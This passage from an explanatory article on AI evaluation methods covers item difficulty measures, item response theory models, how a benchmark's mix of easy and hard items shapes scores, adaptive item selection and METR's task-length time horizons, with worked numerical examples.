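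A paper that tests an old model can still be right about that model, and Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any experiments with newer models. The data didn't support their prediction that papers with negative conclusions about AI would test more outdated models than papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

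As a remedy, they propose a reporting checklist of 13 items called VERSIO-AI. Three items form its core:

- the exact version of the model;
- whether the paper's claim is about the best available models, models in everyday use, or only the class of model it tested;
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has such a mode.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting these three items would take about two sentences in most papers, and they want journals to reject submissions that omit them. The checklist's other items include the test dates, thinking budget, tools, scaffold, prompting strategy and number of runs per item. The checklist's separate specification instead bases rejection on the model version and the test date, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. Adding the test date to the three core items would be useful because the audit's own results depend so much on it.

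None of the 13 headings covers how many settings the researchers tried or whether they held out items for the final run. A paper could therefore describe the best-scoring prompt in full and still report 69% for a model whose true accuracy is 60%.

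## How the difficulty of an item is defined and estimated

Even with thorough elicitation, a model's score depends on how hard the items are. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of difficulty, and the measures they use can rank the same two items in opposite orders. For example, adding 200 numbers takes a person much longer than solving a short riddle, but more people may get the riddle wrong.

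### Six measures

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human completion time | Times of skilled people doing the task | Minutes or hours | Long tasks can be easy, and nobody can time a task that no one finishes |
| Human success rate | Answers from a group of people | Share who succeed | Depends on who took part and how careful they were |
| Expert rating | Judgements by teachers or specialists | A level, such as 1 to 3 | Experts may misjudge, and usually have human test-takers in mind |
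| Model failure rate | Results from several models | Share of attempts that fail | Depends on which models attempted the item |
| IRT estimate | A table of models' successes and failures | A number on the same scale as the models' abilities | Gives no reason why the item is hard |
| Demand rating | The item's text and a scoring guide | A level for each of several demands | Raters may overlook what makes an item hard for a model |

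Time horizons are based on human completion time, which is easy to understand but doesn't separate the length of a task from the skill it requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) gives the example of an item of ten simple additions, all of which must be right. It takes about ten times as long as one addition but needs no more skill at arithmetic. It is still harder to pass, because a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time gets all ten right only 60% of the time.

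Human success rates have a similar problem, because people make careless mistakes on questions they can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) has 315 questions written to make models fail, and four people answered each one. A reviewer attributed 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to the person who gave them and four to a faulty question or answer key. The success rate can't show how many of the 244 were slips and how many were due to real difficulty.

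Expert ratings are slow to collect, so some researchers ask language models to rate difficulty instead. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared such ratings with the difficulty that students experienced. The models underestimated the difficulty of most questions and gave ratings that were close together, and larger models weren't reliably better. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with the student data, so averaging them wouldn't remove the error.

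### The Rasch model

Item response theory, or IRT, estimates the difficulty of items and the ability of test-takers together. Its simplest version is the Rasch model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. It starts from the odds of success, which are the probability of success P divided by the probability of failure. Suppose the odds equal a model's ability A divided by the item's difficulty D, so that doubling the ability doubles the odds and doubling the difficulty halves them:

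P / (1 − P) = A / D

Taking logarithms, and writing θ for log A and b for log D, gives

log[P / (1 − P)] = θ − b

and solving for P gives the usual form:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half of the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, 88%. Only the difference between θ and b affects P, so the analyst has to choose where zero lies. Here are the probabilities for three invented models and four invented items, with zero set at the ability of the middle model:

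| | Item 1 (b = −1) | Item 2 (b = 0) | Item 3 (b = 1) | Item 4 (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model (θ = −1) | 50% | 27% | 12% | 5% |
| Middle model (θ = 0) | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Strong model (θ = 2) | 95% | 88% | 73% | 50% |

If all three models attempt every item equally often, the failure rate is 45% on item 2 and 78% on item 4. But if only the weak model attempts item 2 and only the strong model attempts item 4, perhaps because the results come from different leaderboards, the failure rates become 73% and 50%, and item 2 looks harder.

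The Rasch model can correct this because all three models attempted items 1 and 3. On item 1, the log odds are 0 for the weak model, 1 for the middle model and 3 for the strong one. Subtracting one model's log odds from another's cancels the item's difficulty, which is the same for both, and leaves the difference in their abilities. If the middle model's ability is set to 0, the weak model's is −1 and the strong model's is 2. The weak model's log odds on item 2 are −1, which equals its ability, so item 2 has a difficulty of 0. The strong model's log odds on item 4 are 0, so that item has a difficulty of 2. If the weak and strong models had no items in common, and no third model linked them, items 2 and 4 could not be put on the same scale.

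Evaluators don't know these probabilities, so they estimate θ and b from a table of successes and failures by finding the values that make the table most likely. If every model fails an item, this method gives no finite estimate of b, because the fit keeps improving as b rises. These failures show only that the item is hard for all the models tested, and any exact figure for its difficulty comes from the analyst's assumptions.

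Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer IRT to failure rates because they think an item's difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are as well as on how many fail. They fitted the Rasch model to results from 12 AI models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters, to cover a wide range of ability. But when every AI model attempts every item equally often, the Rasch model ranks the items in the same order as the failure rate does. Its advantage in ranking items appears only when some AI models have no results for some items. This may explain why *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematics problems, found that failure rates and IRT difficulties were about equally related to human ratings.

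### Discrimination and guessing

Some items separate strong models from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter logistic model, or 2PL, gives each item a *discrimination* a, which sets how steeply the probability of success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a model one unit above an item's difficulty, the probability P of a correct answer is 88% if the item's discrimination a is 2 and 62% if a is 0.5. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many items with low discrimination had the wrong answer in the key, as one would expect, since a strong model gets no credit for answering such items correctly.

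With discrimination in the formula, b alone no longer determines which of two items is harder. For example, suppose item X has b = 0 and a = 2, and item Y has b = 1 and a = 0.5. A strong model at θ = 2 solves X 98% of the time and Y 62% of the time. A weak model at θ = −2 solves X 2% of the time and Y 18% of the time, so X is harder for the weak model even though Y has the higher b.

A third parameter, c, allows for guessing:

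P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

On a question with four options, c is about 0.25, so even a very weak model succeeds about 25% of the time. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty now succeeds 62.5% of the time. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that each added parameter improved the fit on most of its data, though formulas with more parameters tend to fit better anyway.

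Once evaluators have estimated the items' parameters, they can hold them fixed and use them to test a new model. Hofmann and colleagues fitted the 2PL to the results of 102 models. They gave each new model the items that would be most informative at its estimated ability, so stronger models got harder items, but all the models were still measured on the same scale. On MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, this method gave steadier results than a random selection with fifty times as many items, and its results better predicted a model's rank on another benchmark.

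### Whether people and models find the same items hard

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated Rasch difficulties for six benchmarks from the results of 4,354 to 5,870 models on each. It compared these estimates with measures such as school grade, expert ratings, number of reasoning steps and answer length. The comparisons used rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means reverse order.

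Most of the correlations with difficulty were weak. The highest were 0.56 for answer length on the competition problems in MATH and 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps on the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. Neither relationship held on other benchmarks. The correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps on MATH and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Kordi and colleagues' results show that common stand-ins for human difficulty, such as answer length, are poor guides to how hard a task is for language models. They conclude more broadly that what makes a task hard for models differs from what people consider hard. The results don't establish this, because none of the measures records whether people got the questions right, and answer length isn't a human judgement. Some human ratings are better guides. In *RIDE*, human difficulty ratings for mathematics problems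 had a correlation of −0.52 with models' average accuracy, so models tended to do worse on the problems that people rated as harder.

How closely model performance matches people's actual results varies widely. *HUME* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between human and model performance across 19 combinations of task and language. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, the open model Aya Expanse 32B solved 47% of the puzzles for which all three human judgements were correct and 18% of those for which all three were wrong. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 72.5% of the puzzles for which all three were wrong, so human failure is a poor guide to which of these puzzles it will fail.

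Agreement was much lower in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), where people and AI agents answered questions about collections of documents. The study used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two test-takers succeed on the same items no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they succeed on exactly the same items. Kappa between people and agents was 0.06 to 0.24, even though their overall accuracy was similar. For pairs of models of similar strength, it was about 0.4 to 0.6. People failed 86 items, and at least 70% of models solved 24 of these. The study attributes such failures to attention fatigue and overlooked negations, so here too the human success rate partly measures how carefully people worked.

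*Humanity's First Exam* found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 subcategories of question, so models tended to do worse where people did better. This probably exaggerates the contrast, because the question writers were looking for questions that models would fail, and the human and model figures come from different, overlapping sets of questions.

Chance also lowers these correlations, since three or four human answers only roughly measure an item's difficulty. Even so, difficulty for people seems to correlate moderately with difficulty for models across kinds of task, and often much less across individual items. An evaluator who wants items that range in difficulty for a particular group of models can't safely rely on human data alone.

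### Items that are hard for only some models

Models also disagree with one another. In the Rasch model and the 2PL, a model with higher ability has a better chance on every item. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, tested a formula without this restriction on 1,348 models and 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks. Their latent space item response model, or LSIRM, places every model and every item on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them:

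log[P / (1 − P)] = θ − b − distance(model, item)

Two models with the same θ can then do well on different items, because each does better on the items near it.

One of the tasks, Web of Lies, asks whether a certain person is telling the truth. The correct answer is "Yes" for 122 items and "No" for 128. The model BgGPT got all of the "Yes" items right and all of the "No" items wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. This is what we would expect if each model gave the same answer every time. Both scored about 50%, but no single difficulty value for the "Yes" items fits both models. A third model, calme, got more than 90% of each group right.

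Models with similar total scores can differ widely in which items they get right across the whole benchmark. A small Phi-3 model and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 3,253 and 3,239 items right, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was correct. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that the models have different strengths, since two models with a 50% chance on every item would also disagree about half of the time. Luo and colleagues found better evidence by predicting results they had withheld from the analysis. Adding the map improved the predictions in all ten trials, even though the formula they started with already accounted for each model's performance on every combination of task and correct answer.

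Part of the pattern comes from how evaluators score the answers. In a separate experiment with 18 models, Luo and colleagues kept the prompt the same and scored answers by the probabilities of either the option labels or the full text of the options. Items with the same correct answer clustered more strongly on the map under label scoring than under full-text scoring. An item's estimated difficulty therefore depends on the evaluation conditions, just as a model's score does.

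### The circularity objection

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that the way AI researchers usually apply IRT doesn't measure capability, which the paper treats as a disposition to succeed under given conditions. It makes three criticisms of the resulting difficulty estimates.

- They are circular. A high b means only that many models failed the item, so it can't explain why they failed.
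- They depend on which models the researchers tested. Adding stronger models or removing weaker ones changes the estimates, although the items and the remaining models are the same as before.
- They don't identify what makes an item hard. Two items with the same b may require quite different skills, and knowing b doesn't help anyone write a new item of the same difficulty.

Voudouris and colleagues also point out that such estimates can't extend to tasks that are too dangerous to run or whose answers no human can check. They address this by defining difficulty before the test, using properties of the task that can be measured without looking at the models' results.

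If the Rasch model is correct, the complaint about the choice of AI models is too strong. For any AI model, the difference in log odds of success between two items is the difference between their b values, because θ cancels out. Adding stronger AI models may move the scale's zero point, but it shouldn't change how far apart the items are.

Difficulty estimates can be very stable. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, split 1,000 open models into two random halves and estimated the difficulty of 14,042 MMLU items from each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.992. But both halves came from the same leaderboard, so this doesn't test whether the estimates hold for other kinds of models. Kordi and colleagues ran a more relevant test on Qwen3 models, which they hadn't used to estimate difficulty, and found that accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth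 of the items to the hardest.

The complaint is right about Web of Lies. If most of the models in the sample behaved like BgGPT, the "Yes" items would look easy, and if most behaved like Hebrew-Gemma, they would look hard. The estimated gap in difficulty between the "Yes" and "No" items would therefore depend on which models the researchers included. How much the choice of models distorts the estimates depends on how badly the Rasch model fits, which researchers can check.

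Stable estimates don't resolve the other two complaints. Most of a thousand models can fail an item without anyone knowing why it is hard. Evaluators can still rank models on existing items without this explanation, but they will have trouble predicting whether a model will succeed at something new.

### Explaining difficulty by the features of a task

IRT can explain difficulty if researchers add features of the items to the formula. In 1973 the psychologist Gerhard Fischer proposed the *linear logistic test model*, or LLTM, which replaces a separate b for each item with a weighted sum of its features. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026) traces a whole family of "explanatory" IRT models back to it. For addition problems, an invented version might be

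b = −3 + 0.5 × (number of digits) + 1 × (number of carries)

A sum of four-digit numbers with two carries has a difficulty of 1, and a sum of six-digit numbers with three carries has a difficulty of 3. A model with an ability of 1 should solve the first kind 50% of the time and the second kind 12% of the time, even if no model has attempted the second kind. The weights still come from test results, but the explanation is no longer circular because the formula's predictions about new items can be wrong. Voudouris and colleagues accept that the LLTM can generalise in this way and criticise IRT without such a theory.

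Features that predict an item's difficulty are hard to find. Paquin and Jain tried nine on MMLU, including the depth of a question's grammar, the rarity of its words and the length of its chain of reasoning. Together, the nine features explained only 3.6% of the variation in difficulty. On new items, they explained about 7% for science and mathematics and 4% for other subjects. An item's subject alone explained 13.5%.

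Paquin and Jain estimate that the text of the items can predict at most about 13% of the variation in difficulty. They based this on a small language model that converts each question and its options into numbers, and a more powerful model might predict more. Features have worked better on tests whose items are all of one kind, explaining 10–30% of the variation. MMLU covers 57 subjects and mostly tests knowledge, and whether a model knows a fact probably depends much more on its training data than on the grammar of the question.

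### Scales for what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues use broader features than word rarity or grammar. They wrote scoring guides for 18 demands that a task can make, each with levels from 0 to 5+. Eleven concern general abilities, such as logical reasoning or modelling other people's minds, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the task is and how long it takes a person, on a logarithmic scale. They record separately how hard the answer is to guess. The item made up of ten additions gets the same level for quantitative reasoning as a single addition, but a higher one for time.

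Each level roughly corresponds to how many people one would have to sample to find someone who can answer the question. At level 3, for example, a random sample of 1,000 people should almost always include such a person, and at level 4 it would take a sample of 10,000. The scales therefore depend on human performance but not on how AI models perform.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. To check its ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 items between them, 50 for each scale. After the five had discussed their disagreements, their ratings agreed with GPT-4o's at an average of 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good. This is consistent with the poor results for language models as judges of student difficulty, because applying a detailed guide to a question is a different task from predicting how many students will get it wrong. Agreement about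 an item's level also doesn't prove that the level affects a model's success.

To test that, Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on the items and trained a separate program for each model to predict its successes from the ratings. They compared this with two methods that used the text of the questions. One used average word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, and the other used a fine-tuned Llama model. The table shows the probability that a method predicts a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen item the tested model solved than for one it failed. Random guessing would score 0.50.

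| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the 18 ratings and the guessing figure predicted success as well as the fine-tuned Llama model did. Their advantage was largest on new benchmarks, where word embeddings did no better than chance. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something about difficulty that carries over from one test to another. Ordinary IRT can't estimate the difficulty of an item that no model has attempted. GPT-4o was both the rater and one of the 15 models tested, but this doesn't seem to have inflated the results, because it was the most predictable model on familiar tasks under all three methods, two of which didn't use its ratings.

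With these scales, a model's measured ability no longer depends on the other models tested. For each demand, Zhou and colleagues define ability as the level at which a model succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences.

The scales meet only part of what Voudouris and colleagues ask for. The raters define difficulty before the test, as the objection requires, but the items come from existing benchmarks, where several demands often rise together. A model that fails items rated high on logical reasoning may be failing because those items also require it to pick out the relevant information. Separating these causes would require items that differ in only one demand.

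Predictions were also weaker for some of the best models. On new benchmarks, the figure was 0.71 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the test had too few very hard items, since the best models often succeeded even at level 5. They propose a second set of guides for levels 5 to 10 and above. Those levels will be hard to link to human performance, because level 10 would require a sample of ten billion people, more than the world's population.

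## How the mix of easy and hard items sets the score

A benchmark's average score depends on how well a model does at each level of difficulty and on how many items the benchmark has at each level. Let w(d) be the share of items with difficulty d, and let s(d) be the model's success rate on those items. Then

score = the sum of w(d) × s(d) over all levels of difficulty

The model's *success curve* plots its success rates against difficulty. The benchmark's creators alone choose the weights w(d), and changing them can reverse the order of two models even if their answers stay the same.

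### Two models that change places

Suppose model A solves 95% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, while model B solves 90% of easy items and 40% of hard ones. Their scores on three benchmarks with different mixes would be:

| Share of easy items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 65% |

If e is the share of easy items, A's lead in percentage points is 5e − 20(1 − e), which is zero when e is 80%. A leads when the share is higher, and B leads when it is lower. All three benchmarks measure the models correctly. A firm should choose A if more than 80% of its staff's questions are easy, and B if fewer than 80% are. Anyone who sees only the tie at 80% will think the choice of model makes no difference.

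Neither the Rasch model nor the 2PL can fit this reversal with a single ability number for each AI model, because both give the more able AI model a better chance on every item. In log odds, A is ahead by 0.75 on the easy items and behind by 0.98 on the hard ones, but under the Rasch model the difference would be the same on both.

A small reversal may be due to chance. If the benchmark has 100 easy items, A's five-point lead on them is less than one and a half standard errors. With 1,000 easy items, the same lead would be more than four standard errors, which chance could not plausibly explain.

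Models also rank differently on different kinds of item. Luo and colleagues compare two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on the reasoning benchmark BBH. OpenBuddy scored 64.97% and Smaug 64.85%, a difference of seven answers out of 5,761. But OpenBuddy did better on adjective order, while Smaug did better on logic puzzles about three objects. Dropping the adjective task from the benchmark could therefore put Smaug ahead.

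In another pair of models, whose totals differed by 17 answers, one did about 30 points better on a set of items when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. Few users would care about that difference, but it affects rankings. Luo and colleagues estimated how much of each model's score came from its success with particular correct answers, such as "Yes" or "A". When they removed this contribution, two models with nearly equal totals moved hundreds of places in opposite directions in a ranking of 1,348.

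### Measuring how uneven a benchmark is

Sun and colleagues worked out how far a benchmark's mix can distort a comparison. They place each item on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is the benchmark's easiest item and 1 its hardest, and compare the benchmark with a target, the mix of difficulties that a user actually cares about. Let D be the average distance that the items would have to move along the scale to match the target. Let L be the fastest rate at which the difference between the two models' success rates changes with difficulty. Then

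distortion ≤ L × D

where the distortion is how much the models' difference on the benchmark departs from their difference on the target mix. If the difference on the target mix is larger than L × D, the benchmark must put the models in the right order.

Suppose model A's lead over model B falls steadily from 5 points on the easiest items to −20 on the hardest, so L is 25 points. On a target with items spread evenly over the scale, B leads by 7.5 points. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, had the largest D from an even spread of any benchmark in the study, at 0.178. The distortion on ScienceQA can't exceed 4.5 points, so B would still lead by at least 3.

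If A's lead instead collapsed at some level of difficulty, L would be much larger and the bound would guarantee little. Estimating L also requires results at every difficulty, including levels where the benchmark has few items. Scores also contain random error, which can matter more than the mix of items. For a benchmark of 500 items, Sun and colleagues' formula for 95% confidence adds about 12 points to the bound with one attempt per item, and about 2 points with 32 attempts. The formula is deliberately cautious, so the typical error is smaller.

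A benchmark can also have gaps, stretches of difficulty with no items. If a model improves only within a stretch no wider than the largest gap, the score may not change, and running the benchmark more times won't help. Sun and colleagues prove that if the improvement covers a wider stretch, enough repetition will reveal it. Developers use benchmark scores to monitor training runs, so a gap could lead them to abandon one that was making progress.

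The study covered 25 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, science, medicine and other fields. Ten departed from an even spread by a D of at least 0.1, among them MATH-500, the programming test HumanEval and the medical test MedQA. Eight had a gap covering at least a tenth of the scale. On AIME24, which has only 30 competition problems, the five largest gaps together cover half the scale. Having more items doesn't guarantee good coverage, since HumanEval has 164 items and a gap of 0.165.

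Sun and colleagues also wrote BenchFill, a program that fills gaps. A language model rewrites existing items to make them slightly easier or harder, and the program estimates the difficulty of each new version by running AI models of known ability on it. Human experts check the final items. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the total size of their three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

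The proof concerns the worst case, so it is less clear how often a gap hides real progress. Sun and colleagues estimated difficulty with the Rasch model, which assumes that a rise in ability improves an AI model's chance of success on every item, most of all on items near its level. If that were exactly right, a gap could never completely hide an improvement, and the ranking of two AI models could never reverse. Both can therefore happen only to the extent that the Rasch model fails to fit, though it may still be accurate enough to put the items in a sensible order.

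### Is an even spread the right default?

Users who know what they need can set the target accordingly. For those who don't, Sun and colleagues recommend an even spread and give a proof to support it. Suppose someone knows one model's average lead over the whole scale but not where on the scale it lies. Under any uneven weighting, the lead might fall where the weights are small. Only even weighting is certain to preserve the average. Sun and colleagues still accept uneven benchmarks that match a stated aim.

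The proof is largely circular. Its premise is that the quantity worth preserving is the model's lead averaged over an evenly weighted scale, which even weighting preserves. Choosing a different average would give a different answer.

Whether items are evenly spread also depends on the scale used for difficulty. Seven tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 minutes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and four of them take less than ten minutes. If the tasks were evenly spaced in minutes over the same range, only about one in seven would. Sun and colleagues rescale Rasch difficulties to run from each benchmark's easiest item to its hardest, so a single extremely hard item can make all the others look bunched together. The finding that ten of 25 benchmarks are far from even applies to this scale and might not hold on another.

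Most users know something about what they need. A hospital can sample the questions its doctors ask, estimate how hard they are and use that mix as the target. Publishing the success rate at each level of difficulty would be a more useful default than any fixed mix. Given rates of 95% on easy items and 20% on hard ones for A, and 90% and 40% for B, readers could apply their own weights.

### Scores near 0% and 100%

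When nearly all of a benchmark's items are too hard for a model, its score stays near zero even as the model improves, which is a *floor effect*. When nearly all are too easy, the score can hardly rise further, which is a *ceiling effect*. Evaluators call a benchmark *saturated* when the best models have reached the ceiling.

These effects can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose that every item on a benchmark has a Rasch difficulty of 0, and that successive models have abilities of −8, −5, −2, 1, 4 and 7. Each model improves on the last by three units, but their scores are 0.03%, 0.7%, 12%, 73%, 98% and 99.9%. The scores barely change at first, rise sharply in the middle, and barely change at the end. A benchmark with a wide range of difficulties would show a more gradual rise.

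Errors in the answer key lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly. If the key is wrong for 4 of every 100 items, a model that solves 98% of the items will appear to fail about six in a hundred, and about two-thirds of those apparent failures will be correct answers marked wrong. For a model that solves 60%, key errors account for only about 6% of the apparent failures. An error rate that hardly mattered when a benchmark was new can therefore dominate later comparisons between the best models. A score of 100% on such a benchmark would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce the key's mistakes, perhaps by having memorized them.

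Suppose a strong model gets 49 of 50 answers right on a test of research calculations, after the evaluator rechecks its failures and corrects several that were due to errors in the human solutions. A better model could gain only one more item, and 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to almost 100%. Rechecking failures is worthwhile, but rechecking only failures can only raise the score, because the evaluator will never find a wrong answer that matches a wrong key.

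### Choosing items to suit the model

An item that a model is almost certain to solve, or almost certain to fail, reveals little about its ability. In the 2PL, the amount an item reveals is its *Fisher information*,

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of success. For a given a, the information is highest when P is 50%. With a equal to 1, an item at the model's own level has an information of 0.25, while an item three units easier, which the model solves 95% of the time, has about 0.045. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Reducing it to 0.3 would take about 44 items at the model's level, or about 246 of the easy ones.

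Fluid Benchmarking, Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive method, uses this formula to pick items. It starts with an estimate of the model's ability and chooses the unused item with the most information at that level. After each answer, it updates the estimate and chooses again, until it reaches its item limit. Because the formula squares discrimination (a), the method seldom picks items with low discrimination, many of which have wrong answer keys.

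Hofmann and colleagues tested Fluid Benchmarking on versions of six language models saved during training and compared it with several existing ways of selecting items. With one of these, which uses ten items per benchmark, a model's predicted rank on a second benchmark of the same ability was off by 20.0 places on average, compared with 10.1 for Fluid Benchmarking. Scores under Fluid Benchmarking also fluctuated less than half as much from one saved version to the next. They rose more consistently during training, with a rank correlation of 0.76 between score and training time, up from 0.48.

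Percentage scores can't be used to compare models under this method, because the program keeps choosing items at each model's level, so strong and weak models both score around 50%. Only the ability estimates are comparable. The program also needs results from earlier models to estimate each item's difficulty, and it can't measure a model that easily solves even the hardest item. Adaptive selection delays saturation by making better use of the hard items, but evaluators eventually have to write harder ones.

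The method also assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. If A and B receive different items, their estimates are comparable only if the models would rank in the same order on every item, but the order of A and B changes between items.

### Scores expressed as a length of task

A score can also be stated as the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's time horizon is a score of this kind, with difficulty measured by how long a task takes humans. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) introduced it and estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes.

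METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope,

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

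This is an IRT formula with the logarithm of human time in place of the item's difficulty. Halving the task's length raises the log odds of success by β.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The log odds of 80% success are log 4, or 1.386, and 1.386/0.6 is 2.31. The task must therefore be 2.31 halvings shorter than 4 hours, which gives an 80% horizon of 240/2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. The same curve gives these probabilities for other lengths:

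| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

For 99% success, the formula gives a horizon of just over one minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

The slope in the example is realistic. According to a forum comment by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which imply a slope of about 0.56. The 80% horizon is more relevant to a firm that needs an agent to work reliably.

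Individual tasks at an agent's 50% horizon can have success rates well above or below 50%. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

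Expressing the score as a task length makes it depend less on the mix. The agent in the example would average 92% on a benchmark of 15-minute tasks and 35% on one of 8-hour tasks, but its horizon would be 4 hours on both if the curve is right. The horizon still depends on which tasks of each length the suite contains. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The people it timed were also new to each task, so a 2-hour task would take a new employee or freelancer 2 hours, but someone who already knew the project might need much less.

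### How well human time predicts difficulty

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time the time a human needs for a task doubles. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape of this relationship from the data, requiring only that difficulty never falls as human time rises. Their version predicted results on withheld groups of tasks better than METR's formula did, by all 12 measures they used.

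In their fit, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises at all. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart. The estimates changed most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, all of which are well behind today's best.

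METR gives each AI model its own slope, so two success curves can cross, as those of A and B do, and the models change places as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis started with a version that gives all the AI models the same slope, so their curves never cross. This version predicted withheld results better than separate slopes did on 11 of the 12 measures, and METR's own tests also favoured a common slope. When these tasks are ordered by how long they take humans, most apparent crossings are probably noise.

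Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. In 83% of cases, an AI model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed. If its chance of success depended only on the task's length, as in the fitted curves, this would have happened in about 60% of cases.

### Uncertainty at the long end

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a model solves and longer ones that it fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks longer than 8 hours from 14 to 31. Even the larger suite soon had too few long tasks. When METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it solved some of the hardest tasks, and Understanding AI notes that METR's confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

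In March, METR (2026) tested how much the result for Opus 4.6 depended on choices in the analysis. The standard method gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | Falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use another reasonable curve | Falls by up to 35% |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Falls by perhaps 30%, but anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
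| Treat every task longer than 8 hours as 8 hours | Falls by 10–15% |

Almost all of the effect of the public tasks came from a few research-engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems, and METR considers the scores legitimate. A few items can therefore change a time horizon by several hours, just as they can change an average score.

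The choice of curve can also lower a model's score when its results improve. METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than its real performance, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures steepens the curve, which shortens the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. Both horizons come from a curve fitted to the whole suite, and neither directly records how the model did on tasks of that length.

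The human times are uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks that nobody completed under timed conditions, METR or an outside expert estimated the length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest probably include many overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

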